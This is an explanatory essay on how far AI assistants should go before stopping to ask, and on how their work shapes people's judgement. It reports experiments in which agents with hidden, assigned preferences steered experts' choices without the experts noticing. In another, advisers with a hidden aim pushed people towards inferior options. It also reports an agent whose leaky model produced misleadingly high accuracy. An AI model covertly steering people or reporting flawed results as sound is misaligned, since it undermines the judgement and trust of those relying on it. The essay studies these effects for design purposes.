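A person can lose control of a decision without losing any skill. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In one of their examples, somebody who cares about a forest but is short of time asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. The person could have written the comment themselves, but if the AI's version misstates their position, the action isn't truly theirs.

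The researchers had Claude rate each conversation for its potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared at the severe level in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and under 1% of those about software development.

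Some of the worst cases involved finished products. Users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner, and Claude wrote complete messages, sometimes with emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before replying. The users seemed to send them unchanged. Some later told Claude they regretted it, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". Signs that people had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. The true figure is probably higher, since a person who regrets a message has little reason to tell the AI.

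In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may like such exchanges at the time even if they wouldn't endorse them later, but acknowledge that some people may simply want to defer. So a developer can't rely on users' ratings to tell when the assistant has taken over too much.

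The study is limited because it mostly measured the potential for harm, the researchers saw single conversations rather than people's lives, and a model rated the conversations. The model came within one level of a human rater in over 95% of the test cases, but that is a generous margin on a four-level scale. Still, the contrast between personal conversations and coding is large, and it gives a reason other than practice to leave work to the person. An apology to a friend is valuable partly because the sender thought about what to say. An assistant asked for one could ask what happened and what the person wants to say, and then help with their wording.

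The grant proposal falls somewhere between code and an apology. Nobody at the foundation minds who wrote the sentences, but if the assistant chooses between the club and the food bank, it decides which families the charity will try to help, and the manager might not endorse its reasons.

### The charge of paternalism

Most people who ask for code want working code, and a lesson would get in their way. The student in Liu's example has a mentor in order to learn, but the manager has an assistant because the charity needs £18,000. If the assistant leaves a section blank for the manager's own good, it overrides an adult's decision about how to spend the day, based on a guess about what the manager will need to know later. That guess could be wrong, for example if the manager is about to retire.

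Not every skill is worth keeping. Sharma and colleagues, who are concerned about AI's influence, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They count this as deskilling but not disempowerment, because it doesn't stop the person from seeing the world accurately or acting on their values. Liu and colleagues grant that people could leave fractions to a calculator, but reply that nobody can learn algebra without understanding them. That is a good reason to make a twelve-year-old practise fractions, but a much weaker one for an adult who passed algebra years ago and wants to scale a recipe.

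Withholding help may also fail to achieve its purpose. Maier and colleagues cite research in which it demotivated weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system, and other research in which people got around the restrictions. Restrictions are hard to enforce, since someone whose assistant refuses to finish a proposal can open a different assistant in a few seconds. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the second, after clearer warnings.

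One reply is to let people choose. ChatGPT's study mode, Gemini's guided learning and Claude's learning modes are optional features that give guiding questions or explanations. This avoids paternalism, but it works only for people who know they need the help. Bastani's students didn't realise that the chatbot had set them back, and a person under pressure to finish will rarely choose the slower mode. Liu and colleagues dismiss such features as "band-aids" because the temptation to hand over the work is always there, and want developers to train AI systems for people's long-term benefit instead. Maier's results suggest this is too pessimistic, since a few messages changed what people asked for while leaving every answer available. A system trained for people's long-term benefit would also still need a way to determine what a particular person wants to be able to do.

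The assistant could also ask what the task is for. Only the person can answer that, and one answer can cover many tasks. If the manager says the charity just needs the money, the assistant should write the whole proposal. If the manager says a new deputy will write these proposals from next year, the assistant could draft five of the answers, leave the deputy to argue for the programme in the sixth, and then comment on the attempt. Asking every time would be a nuisance, and many people would give the quickest answer. Still, an honest "I just need it done" settles the matter, which the assistant can't do by guessing about the person's career.

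The charge of paternalism is weaker when other people depend on the skill. If a doctor chooses to let their ability to spot adenomas fade, patients also bear the consequences, so a hospital that requires regular practice without AI is protecting them. The hospital should make that decision because it knows how often the system fails and who will be on duty when it does. An assistant that left a growth unmarked so that the doctor could practise would put the patient being examined at risk.

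## The case for deciding task by task

People who favour deciding task by task want the assistant to weigh the downsides of each option for each request. The assistant would correct the closing date in a covering letter without comment, but it would check with the manager before spending forty minutes on a grant proposal that might be for the wrong programme.

### Act, ask or do nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out a rule for such choices using a Microsoft program called LookOut. The program read each email as the user opened it. If the message seemed to propose a meeting, LookOut could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something.

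Call that probability p. The program either acts or doesn't, and the user either wants the appointment or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes. Each has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. The expected utility of an option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

- Acting: p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)
- Doing nothing: p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

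The program should act when acting has the higher expected utility. Let B be the benefit of acting when the user wants the appointment, u(act, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted). Let K be the cost of acting when the user doesn't want it, u(nothing, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). The two options are equally good when pB = (1 − p)K, which gives the threshold:

p* = K / (B + K)

If an unwanted appointment does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should act once the probability that the user wants the appointment passes 50%. If the harm is four times the good, the probability has to pass 80%.

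The utility of asking usually falls between that of acting and that of doing nothing. Asking is slightly worse than acting when the user wants the appointment, because the user has to answer, but much better when the user doesn't want it. The utilities in this table are only illustrative.

| What the program does | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Asks | 0.9 | 0.6 |
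| Does nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

With these numbers, the program should do nothing while p is below 29%, ask between 29% and 86%, and act above 86%. The thresholds change with the situation. An unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so the threshold for opening one should be higher. It can be lower when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help is then worse.

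Horvitz also recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when a program is unsure. If LookOut couldn't tell which day a message meant, it showed the most likely week and let the user choose. A plan for a grant proposal similarly commits the assistant to less than a finished proposal would and leaves less to undo.

### Minutes spent and minutes saved

LookOut had to estimate whether the user wanted help at all. The charity's manager has already asked for a proposal, so the assistant is unsure what the manager wants it to contain. The same kind of comparison can show whether the manager should see something early. The figures in this example are also illustrative.

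Let q be the chance that the assistant has misread the request, for instance by choosing the wrong programme. L is the number of minutes the manager loses if the mistake surfaces only in the finished work. An early look at a plan or draft takes c minutes, and d is the chance that the manager spots the misreading there. On average, the early look saves this many minutes:

qdL − c

It is therefore worthwhile when q is greater than c / (dL).

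Suppose a misreading wastes two hours, so L = 120. A plan takes 5 minutes and people spot 60% of misreadings in it, while a draft takes 15 minutes and people spot 90%. The plan then saves 72q − 5 minutes and the draft saves 108q − 15. The last column of the table shows a plan in which people spot only 20% of misreadings.

| Chance of a misreading (q) | Minutes saved by plan | Minutes saved by draft | Minutes saved by plan if people spot 20% |
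|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.4 | −9.6 | −3.8 |
| 20% | 9.4 | 6.6 | −0.2 |
| 40% | 23.8 | 28.2 | 4.6 |

Going straight to a finished product is best when q is below about 7%. A plan is best between 7% and 28%. Above 28%, a draft is best because it reveals enough extra misreadings to justify the extra ten minutes.

The case for the plan depends heavily on d, the share of misreadings people spot in it. A value of 60% may be too high, because He and colleagues found that plausible plans mislead people. With these costs, a plan is worth showing only if people spot more than 30% of the misreadings in it. At 20%, the plan is never the best choice, and a draft is better than finishing once q passes about 14%.

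A well-chosen question can do better than either. If the manager could answer it in two minutes and the answer would expose half of all misreadings, it would be worth asking once q passed about 3% and would beat the plan until q reached 25%. One such question might be "Does the club already have funding for next year?"

Returning a finished product makes more sense when a second attempt would take little of the manager's time. If the manager could see the mistake in the first line and do something else while the assistant wrote a new version, L might be only 30 minutes. Neither the plan nor the draft would then be worthwhile unless q were at least about 28%.

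The weak point is that q is hard to estimate, because an assistant that has misread a request usually doesn't know it. LookOut could learn from a thousand labelled emails, but a small charity has no past requests labelled with what the manager meant. In the example, though, it is safer to overestimate q than to underestimate it. If q is really 20% and the assistant thinks it is 3%, it goes straight to a finished proposal, and the manager loses the 9.4 minutes that a plan would have saved. If q is really 3% and the assistant thinks it is 20%, it shows a needless plan and wastes 2.8 minutes. So an assistant that doubts its estimate should lean towards showing a plan, provided that people can spot mistakes in one.

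The calculation also assumes that the manager will eventually find every misreading. Suppose the manager would miss a quarter of them in the finished proposal, and that sending the foundation a proposal with one of these would do as much harm as losing 40 hours of work. The average misreading would then do as much harm as losing 690 minutes of work. If an early look revealed these misreadings as readily as any others, a plan would be worthwhile once q passed 1.2%, and a draft would be the best choice above about 5%.

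Comparing time spent with time saved leaves out learning and ownership. A manager who is training a deputy may be glad to spend an extra hour on a proposal, and one who has to defend the proposal to trustees may want to have written part of it. Both have reason to prefer that the assistant stop at a draft or plan, even if doing so takes more time than it saves.

### What changes the answer

Ambiguity raises q, but an assistant can sometimes deal with it without stopping. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to give "a robust answer or a safe guess" when a user's intent is unclear, and to state assumptions and ask questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). It also tells them to avoid asking about trivial things by assuming that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would. For the grant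 proposal, a plain, formal style is a safe guess. The assistant can't safely guess between the club and the food bank, because the two proposals would have almost nothing in common.

A misreading does more harm when the work is hard to undo. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The recommended reply offers to show them a list before unsubscribing from anything, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. Showing the list means stopping early, but archiving makes the work easier to reverse, which lowers L and lets the assistant do more before it asks. For the charity, an assistant could save the proposal as a new file and leave last year's version unchanged.

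Easy checking can favour either finishing or stopping, depending on where the mistakes are visible. If they are obvious in the finished product, L is small and the assistant may as well finish. If they are obvious in a plan, d is high and the plan is worth showing. A wrong assumption about staffing might be hard to see in either, so the assistant would have to point it out.

Higher stakes also raise L, and the harm may fall on someone other than the person giving the instructions. If the charity promises the foundation a club it can't staff, the children lose their places. The manager might accept that risk to save an hour, but the calculation should include the harm to the families.

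A person's expertise mostly affects how likely they are to notice a mistake. An experienced manager would notice that a charity's plan asks for money it has already raised, while someone in their first month might approve it. That isn't a reason to give beginners finished products, because they would probably miss the same mistake there. A page on each programme, side by side, would at least show them that there was a choice to make.

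The purpose of a task can matter more than all of this. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a model as a maths tutor and tells it to give hints instead of answers. A ninth-grade student tells the model to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. The recommended reply gives only hints, even though a full solution would be quick to write and easy to check. The developer stated the purpose, so the model didn't have to infer it, as it would for the charity's manager, who has only asked for a proposal.

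### Reliance and scope

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave and why, addresses unstated purposes. The January 2026 version treats people's reliance on Claude as acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. Reliance is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the reliance isn't in their interest.

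By this test, a manager who just needs to raise £18,000 can have a finished proposal, and a student preparing for an unaided exam should get hints. The test is harder to apply when the person hasn't stated their aims, because Claude has to predict what they would think on reflection. After a year of delegating proposals, a manager might be delighted, or might regret it if they found that nobody at the charity could explain its case to a funder. The test also covers only reliance, so a manager could endorse delegating the proposal and still get one for the wrong programme.

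OpenAI's October 2025 rules on autonomy address that kind of misunderstanding. They require the assistant and the user to share a clear understanding of which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects, such as spending money or using private data, are acceptable, and when the assistant must pause for clarification or approval. A product can set this scope by design, as when the user of a coding app has chosen to apply changes automatically. Otherwise, the assistant and the user can agree on it at the start.

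In OpenAI's example of such an agreement, a user asks for flights, a hotel and local transport for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant lists what it will reserve, says it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights, and proposes a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours. It then asks whether this is right. The user can correct the budget in a few seconds, and the assistant doesn't have to ask about each booking.

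According to OpenAI, a good scope settles the most consequential uncertainties without needless exchanges. If the assistant asks people to confirm too many trivial actions, they could start approving everything automatically. Once the user has agreed to a scope, the assistant must keep to it, even if going further seems to be in the user's interest. If a wider scope would substantially improve the result, the assistant should ask for one. Every scope has a time limit, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new one.

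A scope, like a plan, helps only if it covers the decisions that matter. For example, an assistant told to write the proposal but not submit it could follow that instruction and still choose the wrong programme.

OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants its models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The revision groups the guidance under five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and reports that OpenAI has added defaults on supporting it.

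Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions philosophically and practically similar. But he complained that many of the new examples have answers nobody would dispute, so a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. This is a particular problem for deciding where to stop, because a plan, a draft and a finished product can all be defensible responses to the same request.

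### First attempts with agents

People also differ in what they want from an assistant. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Each person tried two tasks, drawn from planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before. The researchers chose simple tasks, which participants generally completed.

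Shome and colleagues still found five barriers. People didn't know what the agents could do or how much detail to give them. The agents relied on people to trust them with passwords and personal decisions before they had earned that trust. They didn't adapt to different ways of working, they produced more text than some people could follow, and they were poor at recognising their own mistakes and limits.

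Some participants wanted to help design every slide, while others were happy for the agent to choose an outline and build the whole set. The agents tended to assume that everyone wanted little involvement. One person asked for slides about bats and got photographs with hardly any text. "It thinks I'm an expert at bats," the participant said. Another was annoyed that the agent hadn't asked what kind of hotel room they wanted. Some people also wanted regular progress updates, while others wanted only the final result.

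The agents could also stop too early, or stop without making it clear why. Operator repeatedly asked people to take control of its browser and sign in to Google Slides, and some thought it was asking them to make the slides themselves. One participant complained, "you're throwing the job back at me". When a website blocked Operator, it generally froze without an error message, so people couldn't tell whether it was working, waiting or stuck.

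People's ratings of the agents depended on the task. On a 100-point usability scale, Manus scored 20.8 points higher than Operator for making slides, but 10.8 points lower for planning a holiday. Only 9 to 13 people rated each combination of agent and task, so the study could have missed modest differences. Shome and colleagues treat the comparisons as descriptive because seven people did the same task with both agents, so the two sets of ratings weren't fully independent.

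The study recommends that agents ask at the start of a session how much autonomy the person will accept and when to defer to them. Agents should also let people review and edit a plan, and distinguish work that is complete from work that is blocked or uncertain. These proposals are based on what went wrong in the study, which didn't test them. Newer agents probably get stuck less often, but even an agent that never gets stuck has to find out whether the person wants to help with a task such as making slides.

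### Handing off and working alongside

Professionals also change how involved they are as the work goes on. For *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an agent that works on the same canvas as the user in Figma, a design program. Ten professional designers tried the first version. It sometimes misunderstood or reversed changes they made while it was working, so the designers this happened to stopped making them. A second version, called Cleo, could distinguish the user's changes from its own and adjust its plan.

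Twelve designers used Cleo to design web pages, making 255 requests between them. They later watched recordings of their work and explained what they had been doing.

| What the designer did while Cleo worked | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Watched | 70.2% |
| Turned to other work | 69.4% |
| Worked on the design alongside it | 33.7% |
| Gave further instructions or a new task | 26.7% |
| Stopped it | 7.1% |

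The shares add up to more than 100% because designers often did several of these things during one request. They ignored Cleo throughout 29.8% of requests.

Designers who didn't yet know whether Cleo could do a task often watched it to the end before deciding how far to rely on it. Those who knew what it could do left it alone when their own work was more important. They were more likely to join in when they had nothing else to do and a change, such as adjusting the spacing between two elements, was easier to make than to describe.

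Designers sometimes stepped in to correct Cleo. The quality of its work fell below what the designer would accept in 15.3% of requests, and it took the task in an unintended direction in 10.6%. But designers also stepped in when nothing had gone wrong. In 14.5% of requests they wanted to see or use a result sooner, and in 4.3% the unfinished work gave them a new idea. A better agent would make fewer mistakes, but people might still want to see its work early for these other reasons.

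The same chance of a misreading can justify a plan for a two-hour job but not for a three-minute one. If the 10.6% were used as an estimate of q, it would fall in the range where a plan is best. But the designers made a request about every three minutes, so a misreading set them back very little, and a plan that took five minutes to read would have wasted time.

The study also shows how hard it is for an assistant to choose the right moment to stop. That moment depended partly on how busy the designer was, which an assistant often can't see, and it could change during the work. An agent whose work is visible and editable throughout doesn't have to choose a single moment, because the person can step in at any time. Some designers suggested that such an agent should show every operation when the stakes are high, and larger steps when speed matters more.

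Son and colleagues studied only 12 people with one agent, and a web page suits this arrangement unusually well because a designer can see at a glance that a heading is too big. The charity's manager would have to read a half-written budget to find anything wrong with it. Watching also takes attention that people who favour finished products want to save.

### Knowing what to expect

A fixed stopping point has the advantage that people know what they will get. An assistant that decides task by task might give a manager a finished proposal on Monday and answer a similar request with three questions on Thursday, so the manager can't plan around what it will return. If the assistant usually asks about doubtful points, the manager may also assume that a proposal without questions has no doubtful points, when in fact the assistant has underestimated the chance that it misread the request.

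One remedy is to let people control when the assistant stops. Horvitz let LookOut's users set the thresholds for asking and acting, or rate the possible outcomes and have the program calculate the thresholds. Users could also turn off automatic help and have LookOut display a small red mark whenever it would have acted. Someone who did this for a week could see how the program would behave before letting it act on the calendar.

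Few managers will want to set a probability threshold for grant proposals, but many could give instructions such as "always ask me which programme to propose" or "never ask about wording". Those instructions may need revising, because people don't always delegate the way they say they would.

Published defaults can help people who never change a setting. OpenAI accepts that a model could in theory work out many of its choices from general principles, but argues that doing so on the spot is impractical and makes its behaviour less predictable, so it writes down defaults that users and developers can override. A developer could also set defaults for when the assistant should stop. For example, the assistant could finish small edits that are easy to undo, but show a plan before any job that will take more than half an hour.

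Before it begins, the assistant can also say where it will stop, for example, "I'll write the whole proposal for the after-school club and stop before submitting it." The manager can read this in a few seconds. The stopping point would still vary from task to task, but the manager would know what to expect from this one and could object to the choice of programme before the trustees' meeting.

Announcing where it will stop doesn't make an assistant's silence any more reliable, because an assistant that misjudges a task will announce the wrong stopping point just as confidently. A few stops that don't depend on its judgement would give some protection. If the assistant always waits for approval before submitting anything, the manager has a chance to catch even a misreading the assistant thought almost impossible.

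## Whether people check and understand the work they are handed

Waiting for approval protects the charity only if the manager reads the proposal and can tell when something in it is wrong. The other stopping points also depend on someone to correct the draft, object to a bad plan, or notice what the assistant decided while finishing the work.

People often can't read all the work that AI agents hand them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read all their agents' output. They responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so they now choose what to read.

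### Earlier research on automation bias

Researchers studied automation bias in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals long before people used language models at work. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and novices showed it, and that training and instructions didn't prevent it. People monitored machines poorly when other tasks competed for their attention, and the charity's manager nearly always has other tasks.

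Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies in 2012, concentrating on health care. Where they could pool results, wrong advice from a decision-support system raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. A doctor who would misjudge 20 cases in 100 without advice would misjudge about 25 with wrong advice. Most research still found that such systems improved performance overall. The review also suggests that people are less prone to over-rely on a system when it gives them information instead of a recommendation.

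Wrong advice from a language model can do similar damage. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with ChatGPT-4o's advice available on each. All had completed at least 20 hours of training in using AI. Half, chosen at random, received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. Because both groups had advice, the trial can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

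Skilled people can also be misled by the information they are given. The neuroscience magazine The Transmitter describes an experiment in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer help. The six most skilled readers detected fewer of the difficult cancers with the help. In another experiment, researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with altered asking prices. The prices influenced both groups equally. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

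Other studies have found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compares 37 studies of people using AI systems to analyse data and make decisions. Some found the bias in specialists and others did not, even when the systems did a similar share of the work. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute such contradictions partly to experiments with poorly described tasks, no real work context, or participants who would never use the system. A doctor can often choose a treatment from the patient's data alone, while a volunteer with no medical training has little to go on except the machine's advice. Experiments on untrained volunteers may therefore exaggerate how much specialists defer to AI in their own field.

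People can also trust a machine too little. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study often overrode the AI's confident predictions, as The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) points out. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people with too much to process sometimes accept whatever the AI recommends and sometimes stop using it, and nobody yet knows why they do one or the other.

Their survey also describes customisation bias, in which people trust an AI's output too much because they mistakenly believe it reflects their own knowledge or input. A manager who has changed three lines of a plan might trust the resulting proposal more because of those edits, even if the serious mistake is in a line they didn't change.

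### An agent with randomly assigned preferences

Most of this research counts mistakes, so it can't show whether people defer to the AI on choices with several defensible answers. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Herdagdelen and colleagues tested whether experts make those decisions.

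The study recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with whether one thing causes another. They analyzed data on a fictional farming cooperative that subsidized an advisory service for its members. About 40% of the farms had enrolled. The board would extend the service to every farm if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and would otherwise close it. Each analyst worked with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and submitted an estimate, a range of uncertainty and a recommendation.

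The board hadn't said what it meant by productivity. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the choices this left to the analysts:

| Decision | One defensible option | Another defensible option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time between enrolled and other farms | Compare the farms' levels directly and adjust for their differences |
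| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| How to weight them | Count every farm equally | Count farms in proportion to their production |

新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that each of these choices could move the estimate by several percentage points. In an invented example, the advice raises output by 8% on a small farm that grows 100 tonnes and by 1% on a large one that grows 900 tonnes. Counting the farms equally gives an average gain of 4.5%, so the board should extend the service. Weighting them by production gives 17 extra tonnes on 1,000, or 1.7%, so it should close the service. A board could reasonably care about either the gain to a typical member, which the first figure describes, or the gain to the whole cooperative, which the second describes.

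A coin flip determined which option an analyst's agent would favour for each decision, including the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, not to falsify any data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that anyone had assigned the agent its views, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the study.

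Across four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, when chance would have produced 50%. If the decisions were independent, an analyst would follow the agent on all four 55% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

The table gives the effects that Herdagdelen and colleagues registered in advance. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the agent's preference made no difference.

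| Outcome | Effect of the agent's preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option on the four analytical decisions | +72 percentage points | below 0.001 |
| Abandoning a position the analyst had already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |
| Recommending a policy that didn't fit the analyst's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |

The first row restates the 86%. On average, analysts chose an option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 points. The second row covers analysts who had already taken a side. When the agent disagreed with them, 60% switched.

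The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and could be due to chance. By that stage, an analyst had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, so the agent's opinion could have less influence. But its earlier opinions had already helped to produce that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues used the coin flips for the four analytical decisions to predict whether analysts recommended extending or closing the service. The predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

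### How the analysts explained their choices

The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to explain those decisions, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. When rating whose recommendation it was, 52% said it was more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

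An analyst might have ordinary reasons for not mentioning the AI agent. When asked why they weighted farms equally, an analyst will usually give the argument for equal weights without saying who first suggested it. The omission matters if a reader takes the explanation as evidence of independent thought. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

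The order of the conversation probably added to the agent's influence. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, which KIberblick compares to anchoring. Many analysts may have had no opinion yet for the agent to change, since in 39% of the decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and Herdagdelen and colleagues attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option".

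More experienced analysts weren't reliably harder to influence. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports the same for those with more education, a higher opinion of their own expertise, or less trust in AI. But the study had only 50 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between such groups. All the analysts had passed a test of causal inference, but they were new to farming, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. A specialist in farm economics might have started with firm views on how to measure productivity.

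### How far to trust the 86%

Herdagdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Researchers register a plan so that they can't choose their measures after seeing which ones give an interesting result, and registering late weakens that guarantee. This is little reason to doubt the 72-point effect, which would be obvious under almost any analysis, but it calls for more caution about the final recommendation, where a different method could move the result across the usual threshold for significance.

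The study also included 11 people who worked without the agent. About six of their 11 analyses (55%) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with about three of the 50 done with the agent (6%). They also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. But 新智元 reports that these 11 had chosen not to use AI, so the comparison wasn't randomised, and they may have differed from the others in skill, patience or familiarity with the tools.

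The 86% doesn't depend on that comparison. All 50 analysts in the main experiment had an agent, and only the coin flips determined which option each agent favoured. The experiment can therefore show that the agents' preferences changed the analysts' choices, but not what the analysts would have chosen without an agent.

The agents had instructions to take a side. An ordinary agent might argue less persistently, but it would still have preferences. In a separate check, an agent with no assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91% of its runs. The study therefore supports the idea that agents can settle such choices in ordinary use, but 86% may be too high for an agent that only mentions what it would do.

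### Following a defensible suggestion

This doesn't show that the analysts made a mistake. Both options were defensible, the agent argued honestly, and an analyst who has never thought about weighting farms may sensibly accept a good argument for one method, as people routinely do with colleagues' suggestions. Herdagdelen and colleagues can't say how many analysts found the agent persuasive and how many just went along with it.

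In an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues, published in September 2026, some AI advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how 233 people rated options for financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an adviser. The advisers with the hidden aim raised the odds that people would prefer the inferior option by roughly five to eight times, yet between 76% and 87% of participants called those advisers helpful. Unlike the farm analysts, these people had a reason to reject the advice, but most didn't notice the adviser's aim.

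In the farm analysts' case, the harm falls mainly on whoever relies on the report. A board that reads a signed recommendation will assume that the analyst considered the main alternatives. If the board hires a second analyst who uses the same model, the two reports may agree because the model has the same default preferences both times. According to IT之家, Herdagdelen and colleagues warn of this false consensus, and of the same problem in AI safety reviews that ought to be independent.

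The same could happen with grant proposals. If 500 charities ask the same assistant which programme to put forward, and it usually recommends education, food banks could lose funding even if no manager makes an error.

### Label leakage

The farm analysts mostly produced technically sound work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people understood what they were submitting on a task where an AI agent's default answer had a serious technical fault.

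Twenty professionals at a large technology company took part in the study, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering. Each had 30 minutes to build a prototype that would predict which employees were likely to leave a company, using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model. The company had used the same task when hiring data scientists, and those applicants had several days to complete it without AI.

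The data described how employees worked but, as the written brief stated, didn't record who had left. It therefore lacked the label, the answer a machine learning model learns to predict. Participants had to invent a substitute label and consider what they could prove with a model trained on it.

In pilot tests, the agent solved this problem badly. It made up a rule for who had "left", and then trained a model to predict the result from the same information the rule had used. This is a form of label leakage, in which the information given to a model already contains the answer it is supposed to predict. Suppose the agent decides that anyone with fewer than five meetings and fewer than 30 emails a week has left:

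| Employee | Meetings a week | Emails a week | Label produced by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 2 | 15 | Left |
| Beth | 3 | 90 | Stayed |
| Carlos | 12 | 20 | Stayed |
| Dana | 1 | 10 | Left |

A model trained on meetings and emails will soon reproduce the agent's rule and match its answers for all four people. That perfect score doesn't show that the rule is right, since Amir may be on parental leave and Beth may have resigned in March. Keeping meetings and emails out of the model's inputs would remove the circularity, but the company would still need real departure records to find out whether the rule identifies people who leave.

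Label leakage is easy to miss because it makes the results look excellent. In the pilot tests, the agent reported accuracy of about 90% or more. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 had label leakage and didn't notice it, including four whom Ma and colleagues classed as experts in data science. Only two people, both data scientists, recognised the problem or deliberately avoided it.

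### Complete notebooks and poor understanding

Participants submitted a notebook, a document that combines code, results and commentary. Ma and colleagues separately scored how much of the required work it contained and how valid that work was. They also asked participants what model they had built, how it defined leaving, which information it used, whether the original data had a label, and whether the model had leakage.

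The seven people who understood their work best had notebooks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the other 11. Two more people had done too little for the researchers to assess their understanding. The first group's work was somewhat more valid, at 62% compared with 51%, but that difference could be due to chance.

People's ways of starting the task help to explain the gap:

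| How the person began | People | Average completeness | Average validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted the task into the agent | 9 | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and divided up the task | 5 | 18% | 65% |

Two designers submitted complete notebooks but scored zero for understanding. One sent the agent only two prompts, the first giving the whole task brief and asking for a plan to fulfil it, and the second asking whether the result met the requirements. The other tried to read the agent's output line by line and narrated most of it aloud. Neither realised that the data had no label, and neither could explain how their model worked. A third designer also kept reading the output, admitting that they "cannot really pick out issues, but I will keep reading".

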